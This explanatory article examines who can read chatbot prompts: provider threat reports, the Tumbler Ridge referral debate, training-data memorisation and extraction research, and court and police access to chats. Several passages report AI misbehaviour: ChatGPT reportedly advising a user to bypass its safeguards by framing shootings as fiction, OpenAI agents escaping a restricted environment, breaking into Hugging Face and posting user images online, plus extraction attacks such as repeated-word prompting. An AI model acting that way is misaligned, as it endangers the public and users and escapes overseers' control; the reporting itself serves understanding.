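The same report also covered a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, which it refused. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), he had also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad. Many office workers use chatbots to edit internal documents, as he did, and OpenAI publicly disclosed what his contained.

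OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes banned accounts that promoted a supposed Israeli think tank while hiding their Russian origins. Few readers will sympathize with these users, but the provider alone decides whose conversations belong in such a report, and no technical safeguard would stop it from choosing badly.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

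In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a young user from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described violent scenarios to ChatGPT. Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that roughly a dozen employees discussed the case and some urged the company to tell the authorities. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

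On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Human reviewers had considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. Based on what they could see at the time, they found no "credible and imminent planning".

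The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system to detect banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public. The company gave the account to the police after the shooting. A ban without a referral can therefore leave a provider knowing less than before, if the user returns under an identity that its reviewers have no reason to watch.

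O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time before the company could judge that violence might be imminent. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags violence.

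OpenAI did not say exactly when it had changed the criteria, although Global News asked. O’Leary's letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned under the old ones, as long as it still had the conversations. Neither the letter nor the April post mentions such a check.

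In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, had already called for a national threshold at which AI companies must report a flagged user, according to Fortune (2026). A legal threshold would take the decision to report away from the company, but its staff would still have to judge which conversations met it.

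Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April. Survivors and school staff filed 30 more in September, and the provincial government sued separately. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police but that managers decided only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision.

In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데* (Jeong, 2026), a column for a Korean news site, the lawyer Jeong Ho-seon separates the agreed facts from the disputed ones. OpenAI accepts that it banned the account and did not tell the police. Nobody has yet proved who made the decision, how specific the conversations were or whether a police report would have prevented the killings. Jeong adds that OpenAI set its own threshold for reporting, so a case falling below it does not prove that the company had no legal duty to report.

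In December, a judge ordered OpenAI to release most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), so the public may soon be able to judge them. Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If so, its advice showed her how to write prompts that a reviewer would find hard to tell from a novelist's.

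### What happens after a referral

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not publish a figure for any earlier quarter, name the countries involved or say how many arrests were made. The total is therefore not enough to tell whether OpenAI refers more people than it did before the shooting, or how often its referrals are correct.

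In one case, a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded details of the places she went. OpenAI reported him to the police, who arrested him. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He had named a victim and a deadline, so the referral would probably have met even OpenAI's old criteria.

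A case from Brazil is harder to judge. A 36-year-old farmer talked to ChatGPT for about two months. According to the police, the conversations suggested that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son, carry out attacks and take his own life. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held him for 54 days before releasing him in August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

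His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer wrote, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had calmed him, encouraged him or suggested some of the ideas. Diniz (2026) reports in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that experts questioned the limits of such evidence and stressed that whole conversations need to be examined. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, ChatGPT's replies are a central part of the case against OpenAI.

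According to the news aggregator Particle News, a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg, France, asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent, and a police tactical unit arrested him on 3 April 2026 after a warning from the FBI. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and the authorities committed him to hospital after his release from custody. Particle News credits the FBI with detecting the exchange but does not say how the FBI obtained it, so OpenAI may not have referred it.

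### Too little disclosure or too much reading

After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faced pressure to report more people. Doing so also exposes more innocent users, because a company that acts on vaguer signs of danger has to read more of a conversation to interpret them and will report more people like the man in Strasbourg. Users who fear this may stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts, and they might then miss the encouragement to seek help that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to give.

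Privacy law can discourage companies from reporting users. Jeong argues that under Korean law, a platform has no statutory duty to report ordinary plans for violent crime. If it volunteers a user's conversation to the police, it may have to prove that somebody's life or safety was in urgent danger. A company could face a negligence claim if it doesn't report a conversation and a privacy claim if it does.

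Jeong also thinks that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looks, because it has taken control of the risk. This would reward providers for knowing less, but if they abandoned detection, they would miss attackers they now catch. He recommends that companies decide in advance who chooses whether to act and by what criteria, and that they keep a record of their reasons that nobody can change later. Anthropic's log records that a reviewer opened a conversation, while Jeong's record would also show why the company acted or did nothing, which the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases are trying to find out.

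OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, with anonymised examples and data on how well its safeguards work. It has not promised to include referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. To judge whether its threshold for referral is too high or too low, outsiders would also need to know how many referrals were false alarms, and how many attackers its reviewers had seen but not referred.

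## Can a prompt resurface through model training?

Staff read only some conversations, but a provider may train new models on any consumer chat whose owner's settings allow it. If a model memorised the clerk's contract during training, a competitor might obtain her supplier's prices by asking the right question. Researchers have repeatedly recovered training text from models. However, nobody has publicly documented a user's prompt reaching another user through a trained model, and the two stories people usually cite, from Samsung and Amazon, do not show that it happened.

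### Who trains on which chats

OpenAI trains on chats from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans by default. Users can stop this by switching off "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) described Anthropic's approach to training on user data as "opt-in". Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) changed this, giving existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether the company could train on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up, but the training option is already switched on, as Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* points out. Anthropic accurately calls this a choice, but many people will accept the default.

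Google ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, which also saves the user's chat history, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Used unless the user opts out | Used if the training setting is on | Used while Keep Activity is on |
| Private mode, not used | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
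| May be used despite an opt-out | Conversations the user rates | Conversations the user rates or the safety software flags | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats |
| Business accounts | Not used unless the customer opts in | Not used unless the customer opts in or a user sends feedback | Not used without the customer's permission |

Users can easily trigger the feedback exception by accident. If the clerk has opted out of training but presses thumbs-down because ChatGPT misread a clause in her contract, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a user submits feedback to Google, it also collects files from the last 24 hours of chats, so an evening complaint about a recipe could include a contract from that morning.

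Even on a business account, Anthropic may train on a conversation if someone rates it with the thumbs buttons. An employer that has signed a no-training agreement with Anthropic should therefore tell its staff what the buttons do. Google doesn't use feedback from its Workspace customers to train the generative models behind that service.

Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations is narrower than it looks. It uses them mainly to improve the systems that detect harmful content, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

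Opting out late has more effect at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations, while Anthropic also stops using the user's stored chats in future training. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate control for training on "full environments", which the ChatGPT switch does not change.

Before training, Anthropic removes the link between a chat and the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI also reduces the personal information in its training data. As with de-identified chats, these steps protect the clerk better than they protect her supplier's pricing formula, because software can't recognise a formula as easily as an email address.

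### How researchers measure memorisation

During training, software shows a model a passage and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the passage slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, this mostly teaches the model general patterns. Models do not store text like a database and can't consult the original data once training is over, as Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains, but the adjustments can still leave a model able to reproduce particular passages word for word.

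Researchers call a passage extractable if the model completes it exactly when given its opening. They typically test this by giving the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage from its training data and comparing its continuation with the next 50. The clerk's contract might contain the sentence "The Supplier may raise the Unit Price once a year by the change in the steel index plus 2.4%." If a model trained on her chat were given the words up to "by" and produced the rest, that would look like memorisation. But an outsider would need to guess the opening, and the model would have to assign this ending a higher probability than the endings in thousands of similar contracts.

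This test can miss memorised text because it usually takes the model's most probable continuation, while a real user may ask the same question many times and get different answers. If the true ending has a 1% chance of appearing each time, it will probably never be the top answer. But an attacker who asks hundreds of times will probably get it, as with best-of-N jailbreaking. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hayes and colleagues, who for this reason proposed measuring the probability of extraction instead of a yes or no.

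The test can also produce false alarms. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises studies that counted very short passages, which a model could have predicted without seeing them, and studies whose prompts gave away the answer. In one of its examples, ChatGPT exactly reproduces original prose that was not in its training data, because the prompt had supplied the text.

Planted secrets avoid much of this difficulty. HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to see who would use them. Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, put theirs in training data and then measured how strongly the model preferred each one to the alternatives. They called the measure exposure:

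exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. The exposure is that figure minus log₂ of the rank the model gives the true number. If the model rates the true number as the most likely, its rank is 1. Since log₂ of 1 is 0, the exposure is 29.9 bits, the highest possible score. A rank of 1,000 gives 19.9 bits. A model that had never seen the number would rank it at random, and a rank in the middle of the list gives 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

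Researchers can calculate exposure only if they know the secret's format and can see the model's probabilities. Chatbot users usually can't see those probabilities, so exposure is most useful to the provider, which can check a model before releasing it.

Carlini and colleagues did this for Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence, by adding random phrases to its training data, which Google had drawn from millions of users' emails. Even a phrase they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits, meaning that the model ranked it in the top thousandth of possible phrases but was still very unlikely to suggest it to anyone. This is probably the closest published test of the clerk's situation, because the model was trained on real people's private messages. However, Smart Compose was tiny by today's standards, and larger models memorise more.

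### What researchers have extracted

The 2019 team was also the first to extract secrets such as credit card numbers from a neural network, according to *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026). In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages had appeared in only one document in the training data.

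Chatbots at first seemed safer because their makers train them further to answer questions, which makes them less likely to continue a passage of text. Nasr and colleagues (2023) got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while it began producing other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. The team extracted more than 10,000 different passages for about $200. They confirmed these by matching them against text from the internet, a check that could not have identified a passage from a private chat.

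More recent experiments have recovered much longer passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. For the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the text nearly word for word and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4% and then refused to continue. Newer models also memorise. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks models to fix real software bugs, after finding that leading models reproduced the official fixes almost verbatim.

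The internet holds many copies of Harry Potter and of popular software fixes, but not of the clerk's contract. Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that models generated sequences that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as sequences that appeared once. Memorisation also rises with the size of the model and with how much of a text's opening the model receives.

Limited capacity helps explain the effect of repetition. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 32 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model of that size on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text, so the model could have stored at most about one part in 2,000. Morris and colleagues worked with much smaller models, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests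 that a document seen once competes for space with a lot of text the model has seen many times.

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on data without duplicates produced memorised text about ten times less often. Another method, Goldfish Loss, skips randomly chosen tokens during training so that the model never learns a complete passage. It works well against word-for-word copying but does not formally guarantee privacy, as *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) notes.

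A confidential contract pasted once may therefore be less of a concern for an employer than a document that many people paste. If 500 employees ask a chatbot about the same internal manual from their personal accounts, the provider may receive 500 copies. Duplicates are harder to remove when each copy is an excerpt surrounded by a different question. A password in a widely shared script could be repeated in the same way.

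### Training on chats is a special case

Most of these experiments concern pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. A provider could instead use chats for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Each chat would then make up a larger share of the training data, and the model might see it several times. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* cites studies in which fine-tuning made it easier to extract personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in their help pages at which stage they use people's chats, although the risk may depend heavily on it.

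The method of fine-tuning also affects how much a model memorises. Hayes and colleagues (2025) found that code-completion models memorised more when trained directly on examples than when trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. But the models mostly retained examples they had memorised at an earlier stage. The clerk's contract is safer if providers use chats mainly to learn which answers people prefer than if they train a model to reproduce her conversation.

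Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, came closer to recovering prompts. They gave models only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. Because this marker first appears in the later stages of training, the models responded by writing questions like those used in these stages. The team identified these questions by comparing meanings, and estimated that word matching would have missed at least nine in ten of them. This matters for confidential information because a competitor could use a supplier's price formula even if a chatbot paraphrased it. The recovered questions came from datasets that were already public.

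A leak can also consist of data fields. A booking chatbot, for example, converts a conversation into labelled details such as a destination and a date. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) tests for leaks of these details, which a search for copied sentences would miss.

A chatbot may have memorised a passage that it refuses to reproduce. In an experiment described in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT on new data through OpenAI's public API. The fine-tuned model then reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Safeguards that a provider adds after training may therefore hide memorised text without removing it.

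### The Samsung and Amazon stories

In March 2023, Samsung's semiconductor division began letting staff use ChatGPT. Within three weeks, Economist Korea reported, the division had recorded three leaks. One employee pasted in faulty source code from a program that handled equipment measurements and asked for a fix. Another submitted code for identifying defective equipment. A third entered a meeting transcript to get minutes. Samsung limited the length of prompts, then in May banned ChatGPT and similar tools from company devices.

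The three employees had sent Samsung's confidential data to OpenAI, which at the time could train on ChatGPT conversations by default. Samsung feared that other users might eventually receive the data. But no one has shown that OpenAI trained a model on the code, or that ChatGPT gave it to an outsider. The incident is good evidence of how quickly employees will paste secrets into a chatbot, but it doesn't show that a model memorised them.

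In January 2023, Business Insider reported on internal messages in which an Amazon lawyer told employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT. She warned that OpenAI might use it for training and said she had already seen answers that closely matched existing material.

The examples were never published, so nobody outside Amazon can compare the answers with the internal text. The timing also makes training on employees' chats an unlikely explanation. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two months earlier, and the underlying model had finished its main training in early 2022. OpenAI could have used some early chats in the updates it made that winter, but there are simpler explanations. Amazon publishes extensive technical documentation, and job applicants post its interview questions online. An employee who described an internal system in a prompt could also have received a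 very similar description back. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* states that producing a training passage does not by itself prove memorisation, and in Amazon's case it isn't clear that the passage was ever in the training data.

### Would anyone notice?

The lack of documented cases is only partly reassuring. If a chatbot gave a stranger the clerk's contract terms, the stranger could not tell they were real, because chatbots can invent a plausible contract on request. The supplier would probably never see the answer. Providers could investigate much more effectively by planting secrets in the chats they train on and publishing the exposure scores, as the researchers did for Smart Compose.

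User data has, however, escaped from a training system without a model having to memorise it. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which its AI agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting websites. This was the first publicly known example of the company's agents mishandling user data, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. The images came from users who had not opted out of training, and the agents had access to them inside OpenAI's internal training and testing systems.

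OpenAI discovered the cases during a review of its agents' behaviour, which it began after disclosing in July that agents had escaped a restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The image links were not publicly listed, which gave the images roughly the same protection as a shared chat. OpenAI worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the images, but some were still online when it announced the leak. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people.

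The opt-out would have protected these users, as would a business account on its default settings. Anonymisation helped less. OpenAI had removed account details and used software to strip names, contact details and account numbers, but people familiar with its practices told Reuters that such data can still contain personal details. OpenAI also says it can't link the images back to the accounts they came from. This makes it harder for a stranger to identify the users, but it means OpenAI can't tell them their pictures were posted.

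## When can courts, police and opposing parties obtain prompts?

OpenAI chose to report the Florida man who threatened his ex-girlfriend, but the law also gives courts, police and opponents in a lawsuit ways to demand prompts from a provider. They can often get the same conversations from the user, without the provider knowing.

### Four legal tools

Suppose the supplier raises its prices, the clerk's employer refuses to pay, and the supplier sues in an American federal court. Before trial, the case would go through civil discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The supplier's lawyers could request everything the employer's staff wrote about the price clauses, including the clerk's question to the chatbot. The employer could object that the request was irrelevant or out of proportion to the dispute, but confidentiality alone would not be a valid objection.

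A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony, and people outside the lawsuit can receive one. If the clerk had used her own account, the supplier's lawyers might subpoena her for the chat, or try subpoenaing the provider. Lawyers in an American civil case can issue subpoenas themselves, and a judge usually gets involved only if someone objects. Prosecutors also use subpoenas, often through a grand jury.

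To get a search warrant, police must first show a judge probable cause, which means good reason to believe that the search will produce evidence of a crime. Officers search a house or a phone themselves, but when they serve a warrant on an AI provider, the company's staff find the data and send it to them.

In a preservation order, a judge tells a company to stop deleting material that may become evidence. The order doesn't give anyone a copy of the data, and the judge can decide later who may see it. In the meantime, the company keeps users' data past its normal deletion date, so an intruder or another court could still reach it.

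### What the Stored Communications Act restricts

The U.S. Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from disclosing the contents. The exceptions include disclosures made with the user's consent and in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Such emergencies are close to the "imminent and credible" risk that OpenAI looks for before it calls the police.

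American courts have read the Act to mean that someone suing a person can't subpoena her email company for the text of her messages, and has to request them from her. Police can use a subpoena to get basic account details, such as the owner's name and how she pays. The big email companies insist on a warrant before they hand over messages, although the Act would let the government obtain some older messages with less.

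It isn't clear that any of this applies to a chatbot. Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computer storage in mind, and a chatbot user writes to the company's own system rather than sending a message through it to another person. The Act also protects stored material only if the company holds it solely to store or process it for the customer. Consumer terms that let a provider train on chats fit that condition poorly. Business terms that rule out training fit it better, so the clerk may have a weaker claim to the Act's protection at home than her employer has at work. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls the law on access to these records unsettled.

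If the Act doesn't apply, the supplier's lawyers could ask the provider directly for the clerk's chat. OpenAI and Anthropic say they comply with valid subpoenas, according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

Even where the Act applies, it restricts only the company. Police who lawfully search a phone can read the chat history in the app, and a party to a lawsuit has to hand over its own chats. Replies that a user saves on her laptop remain there even if the provider deletes everything immediately. If she deletes them when she already expects a lawsuit, a court may treat it as destroying evidence.

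### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, accusing it of training ChatGPT on the paper's articles without permission, and other publishers followed. They wanted to search ChatGPT's past replies for copied articles, but OpenAI was deleting some of those replies at users' request and under its own policy.

The publishers raised the deletions with Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, in January 2025. She refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, the company still had not said whether it would take such steps without a court order (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

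On 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until she decided otherwise. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the small number it deleted could not add much, and that the publishers were speculating about deleted chats before analysing the saved ones. Wang refused on 16 May in an order that sets out these arguments (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). She thought it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate or whether the saved chats were a biased sample, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

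The publishers' best reason for wanting the deleted chats was that the saved ones might be biased. Someone who uses ChatGPT to read an article without paying may be more likely to delete the conversation, so the saved chats might include too few such people. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that on 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, accepted this as a "permissible inference" and left Wang's order in place. No figures supported the inference. OpenAI also had to keep deleted chats about illnesses, divorces and job applications.

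OpenAI also complained that the order forced it to abandon long-standing privacy norms. Stein was not persuaded because he read OpenAI's user agreement as already allowing it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

### Whose chats the order covered

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and to API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or to API customers using ZDR, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

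The order therefore treated a small company on the Team plan like someone using ChatGPT for free, even though Team, like Enterprise, was a business product. Enterprise customers waited two weeks, until a hearing on 27 May, for Wang to confirm that the order did not cover them. ZDR customers were better protected because OpenAI had no copy of their prompts to keep, so a judge who wanted those prompts would have had to order the company to start recording them.

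In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, Willison argued that the order would put OpenAI at a huge disadvantage because paying API customers might move to a provider whose deletion promises a court had not overridden. Switching would have helped them only until somebody sued the new provider.

The order itself did not give outsiders access to the data. OpenAI stored the data separately and said only a small, audited team of legal and security staff could open it, and only to meet legal obligations.

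### What OpenAI still holds

On 9 October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats. OpenAI could go back to deleting chats within 30 days. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, the publishers could still use the logs already saved, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from accounts that the Times had flagged. The Times could flag more accounts as it searched.

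The agreement excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, to comply with privacy law there. If the clerk had been in Ohio when she deleted her chat about the contract in June 2025, OpenAI might still have it, but the agreement would not have covered the same chat from an office in Manchester.

In its last update, on 22 October 2025, OpenAI said it was holding "limited historical" user data from April to September 2025. The period probably starts before the 13 May order because chats deleted in late April were still within their 30-day retention period when the order was issued. The company said it would not turn the data over to the Times or the court "at this time", and gave no date for deleting it.

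### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also sought chats that users had not deleted. OpenAI was to provide a sample of 20 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024, after software had removed or masked identifying details. The law firm Anderson Kill noted that the sample excluded Enterprise conversations and temporary and deleted chats. The sample was a tiny share of the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI stored.

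OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. In a brief to Stein the next month, OpenAI (2025) described the scale of the disclosure as "irreconcilable" with the rule that discovery must be proportionate. It conceded that Wang had called users' privacy concerns sincere, but said she had then minimised them.

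A search for newspaper names would have missed some evidence, because ChatGPT can repeat an article without naming its source. Chats that don't copy any articles may also matter. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was fair, and the publishers can test that argument by looking at what people use ChatGPT for.

On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld the order, finding Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. District judges normally overturn a magistrate judge's discovery decisions only for a plain mistake, so Stein did not have to decide whether he himself would have ordered the whole sample handed over.

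Stein also rejected a comparison with an earlier securities case about wiretapped phone calls. ChatGPT's users, unlike people whose phones the government taps, had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, as The National Law Review reports. This is true, but they did so to get an answer from a chatbot. Few can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to search their chats, and Stein's distinction does not account for why people shared their data.

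The publishers may search the whole sample but may not copy conversations unrelated to the case, according to Ars Technica. However, as with de-identified training chats, masking may not hide the identity of a user who described an unusual illness in a small town.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. OpenAI had only recently discovered them and had not yet agreed on privacy safeguards with the publishers, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). The publishers wanted them because they date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, so they are more likely than later conversations to contain copied text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The two sets total 108 million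 conversations, and almost none of the users who wrote them had anything to do with the lawsuit.

In July the Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse the company of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accuse it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding its search tools for two years. These are one side's allegations, but the motion gives other AI companies a reason to keep more chats as soon as somebody sues them, whatever their privacy policies promise.

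### Police and prosecutors

The publishers wanted millions of chats, regardless of who had written them. Police usually want to know what one person wrote, but in 2025 American investigators knew some of a user's prompts and wanted to identify the user.

A Department of Homeland Security unit that investigates child sex crimes obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to hand over information about the administrator of a child abuse website, whom the unit was trying to identify. He had discussed his use of ChatGPT with an undercover agent on the site. According to Gizmodo, Forbes found the case in unsealed court records and called it the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. Courts often keep warrants sealed, so there may have been earlier ones.

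Lawyers call this a reverse search because it uses the text of a prompt to find the person who typed it. It is fairly precise if the prompt is long and unusual. If police have only a common question, such as how to remove a bloodstain, the provider might have to identify thousands of innocent people who typed something similar. The search works only if the provider still has the prompts.

OpenAI still reports few disclosures to governments. According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), it disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as in the same months of 2024. OpenAI's own referrals to the police passed 200 in a single quarter of 2026. Police now seem to learn about more users from OpenAI's reviewers than through their own requests, although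 the periods differ and a referral may contain less than a full account history.

Police also have less need to ask providers, because they can look at the user's phone. The Washington Post searched public records and local news and found 12 court cases over two years in which someone cited chatbot conversations. Many of the transcripts came from users' devices. A Missouri man let an officer search his phone without a warrant, and in Michigan a defendant's lawyer volunteered his client's devices as a show of transparency. Investigators in the Los Angeles wildfire arson case also used a ChatGPT conversation, and a Snapchat AI chat was key evidence in a 2024 murder trial in Virginia, according to ABC 17 News.

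Twelve is a minimum, because neither police nor the parties to a civil case have to present in court everything they collect (Waldvogel and De Vynck, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*).

One of the 12 cases was a civil suit about social media rather than AI. A teenager, whom court records call R.K.C., sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that social media had harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In October 2024, when he was 14, he had asked the chatbot to explain his father's remark about a million-dollar settlement, and that private question later reached a newspaper. His side later settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta, and one of his lawyers said the chats had no bearing on the outcome.

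### Legal privilege

In the United States, attorney-client privilege can keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. The work-product rule can do the same for material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation. A chatbot user who asks about her legal problems might hope to claim either protection, but two federal courts reached different results in February 2026.

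Bradley Heppner, who faced charges including securities fraud, had used Claude before his arrest to write reports on his defence strategy, possible arguments and the charges he expected. The FBI found the documents when it arrested him and searched his home on 4 November 2025, and his lawyers later identified about 31 of them, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026). Anthropic did not have to hand over anything. Heppner claimed privilege, partly because he had since sent the documents to his lawyers.

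Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against him from the bench and explained why in a written opinion on 17 February. He reasoned that a conversation with Claude is not one between lawyer and client, because Claude is not a lawyer, and that sending a document to a lawyer later does not make it privileged.

Rakoff also held that the chats were not confidential, citing Anthropic's privacy policy. Under the policy, the company collects users' prompts and Claude's replies, may train on them, and may disclose them to others, including government authorities. In his view, a user who agrees to that can't reasonably expect confidentiality.

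This part of the reasoning is less convincing than the first. Email companies also reserve the right to give data to the authorities, yet clients don't lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. A business contract that forbids training would weaken the argument further. But Heppner's privilege claim would probably have failed even under a better privacy policy, because he would still have been communicating with a machine without his lawyers' involvement.

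His work-product claim failed for the same reason. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, his lawyers conceded that they had not told him to use Claude, and that the documents affected their strategy later but did not reflect it when he created them. Heppner also relied on a rule that lets criminal defendants withhold their own defence documents when prosecutors request evidence. Rakoff found the rule irrelevant because the FBI had taken these documents under a warrant. He left open the possibility that attorney-client privilege could cover a client's conversation with Claude if a lawyer directed it, as it can when a lawyer hires an accountant or translator.

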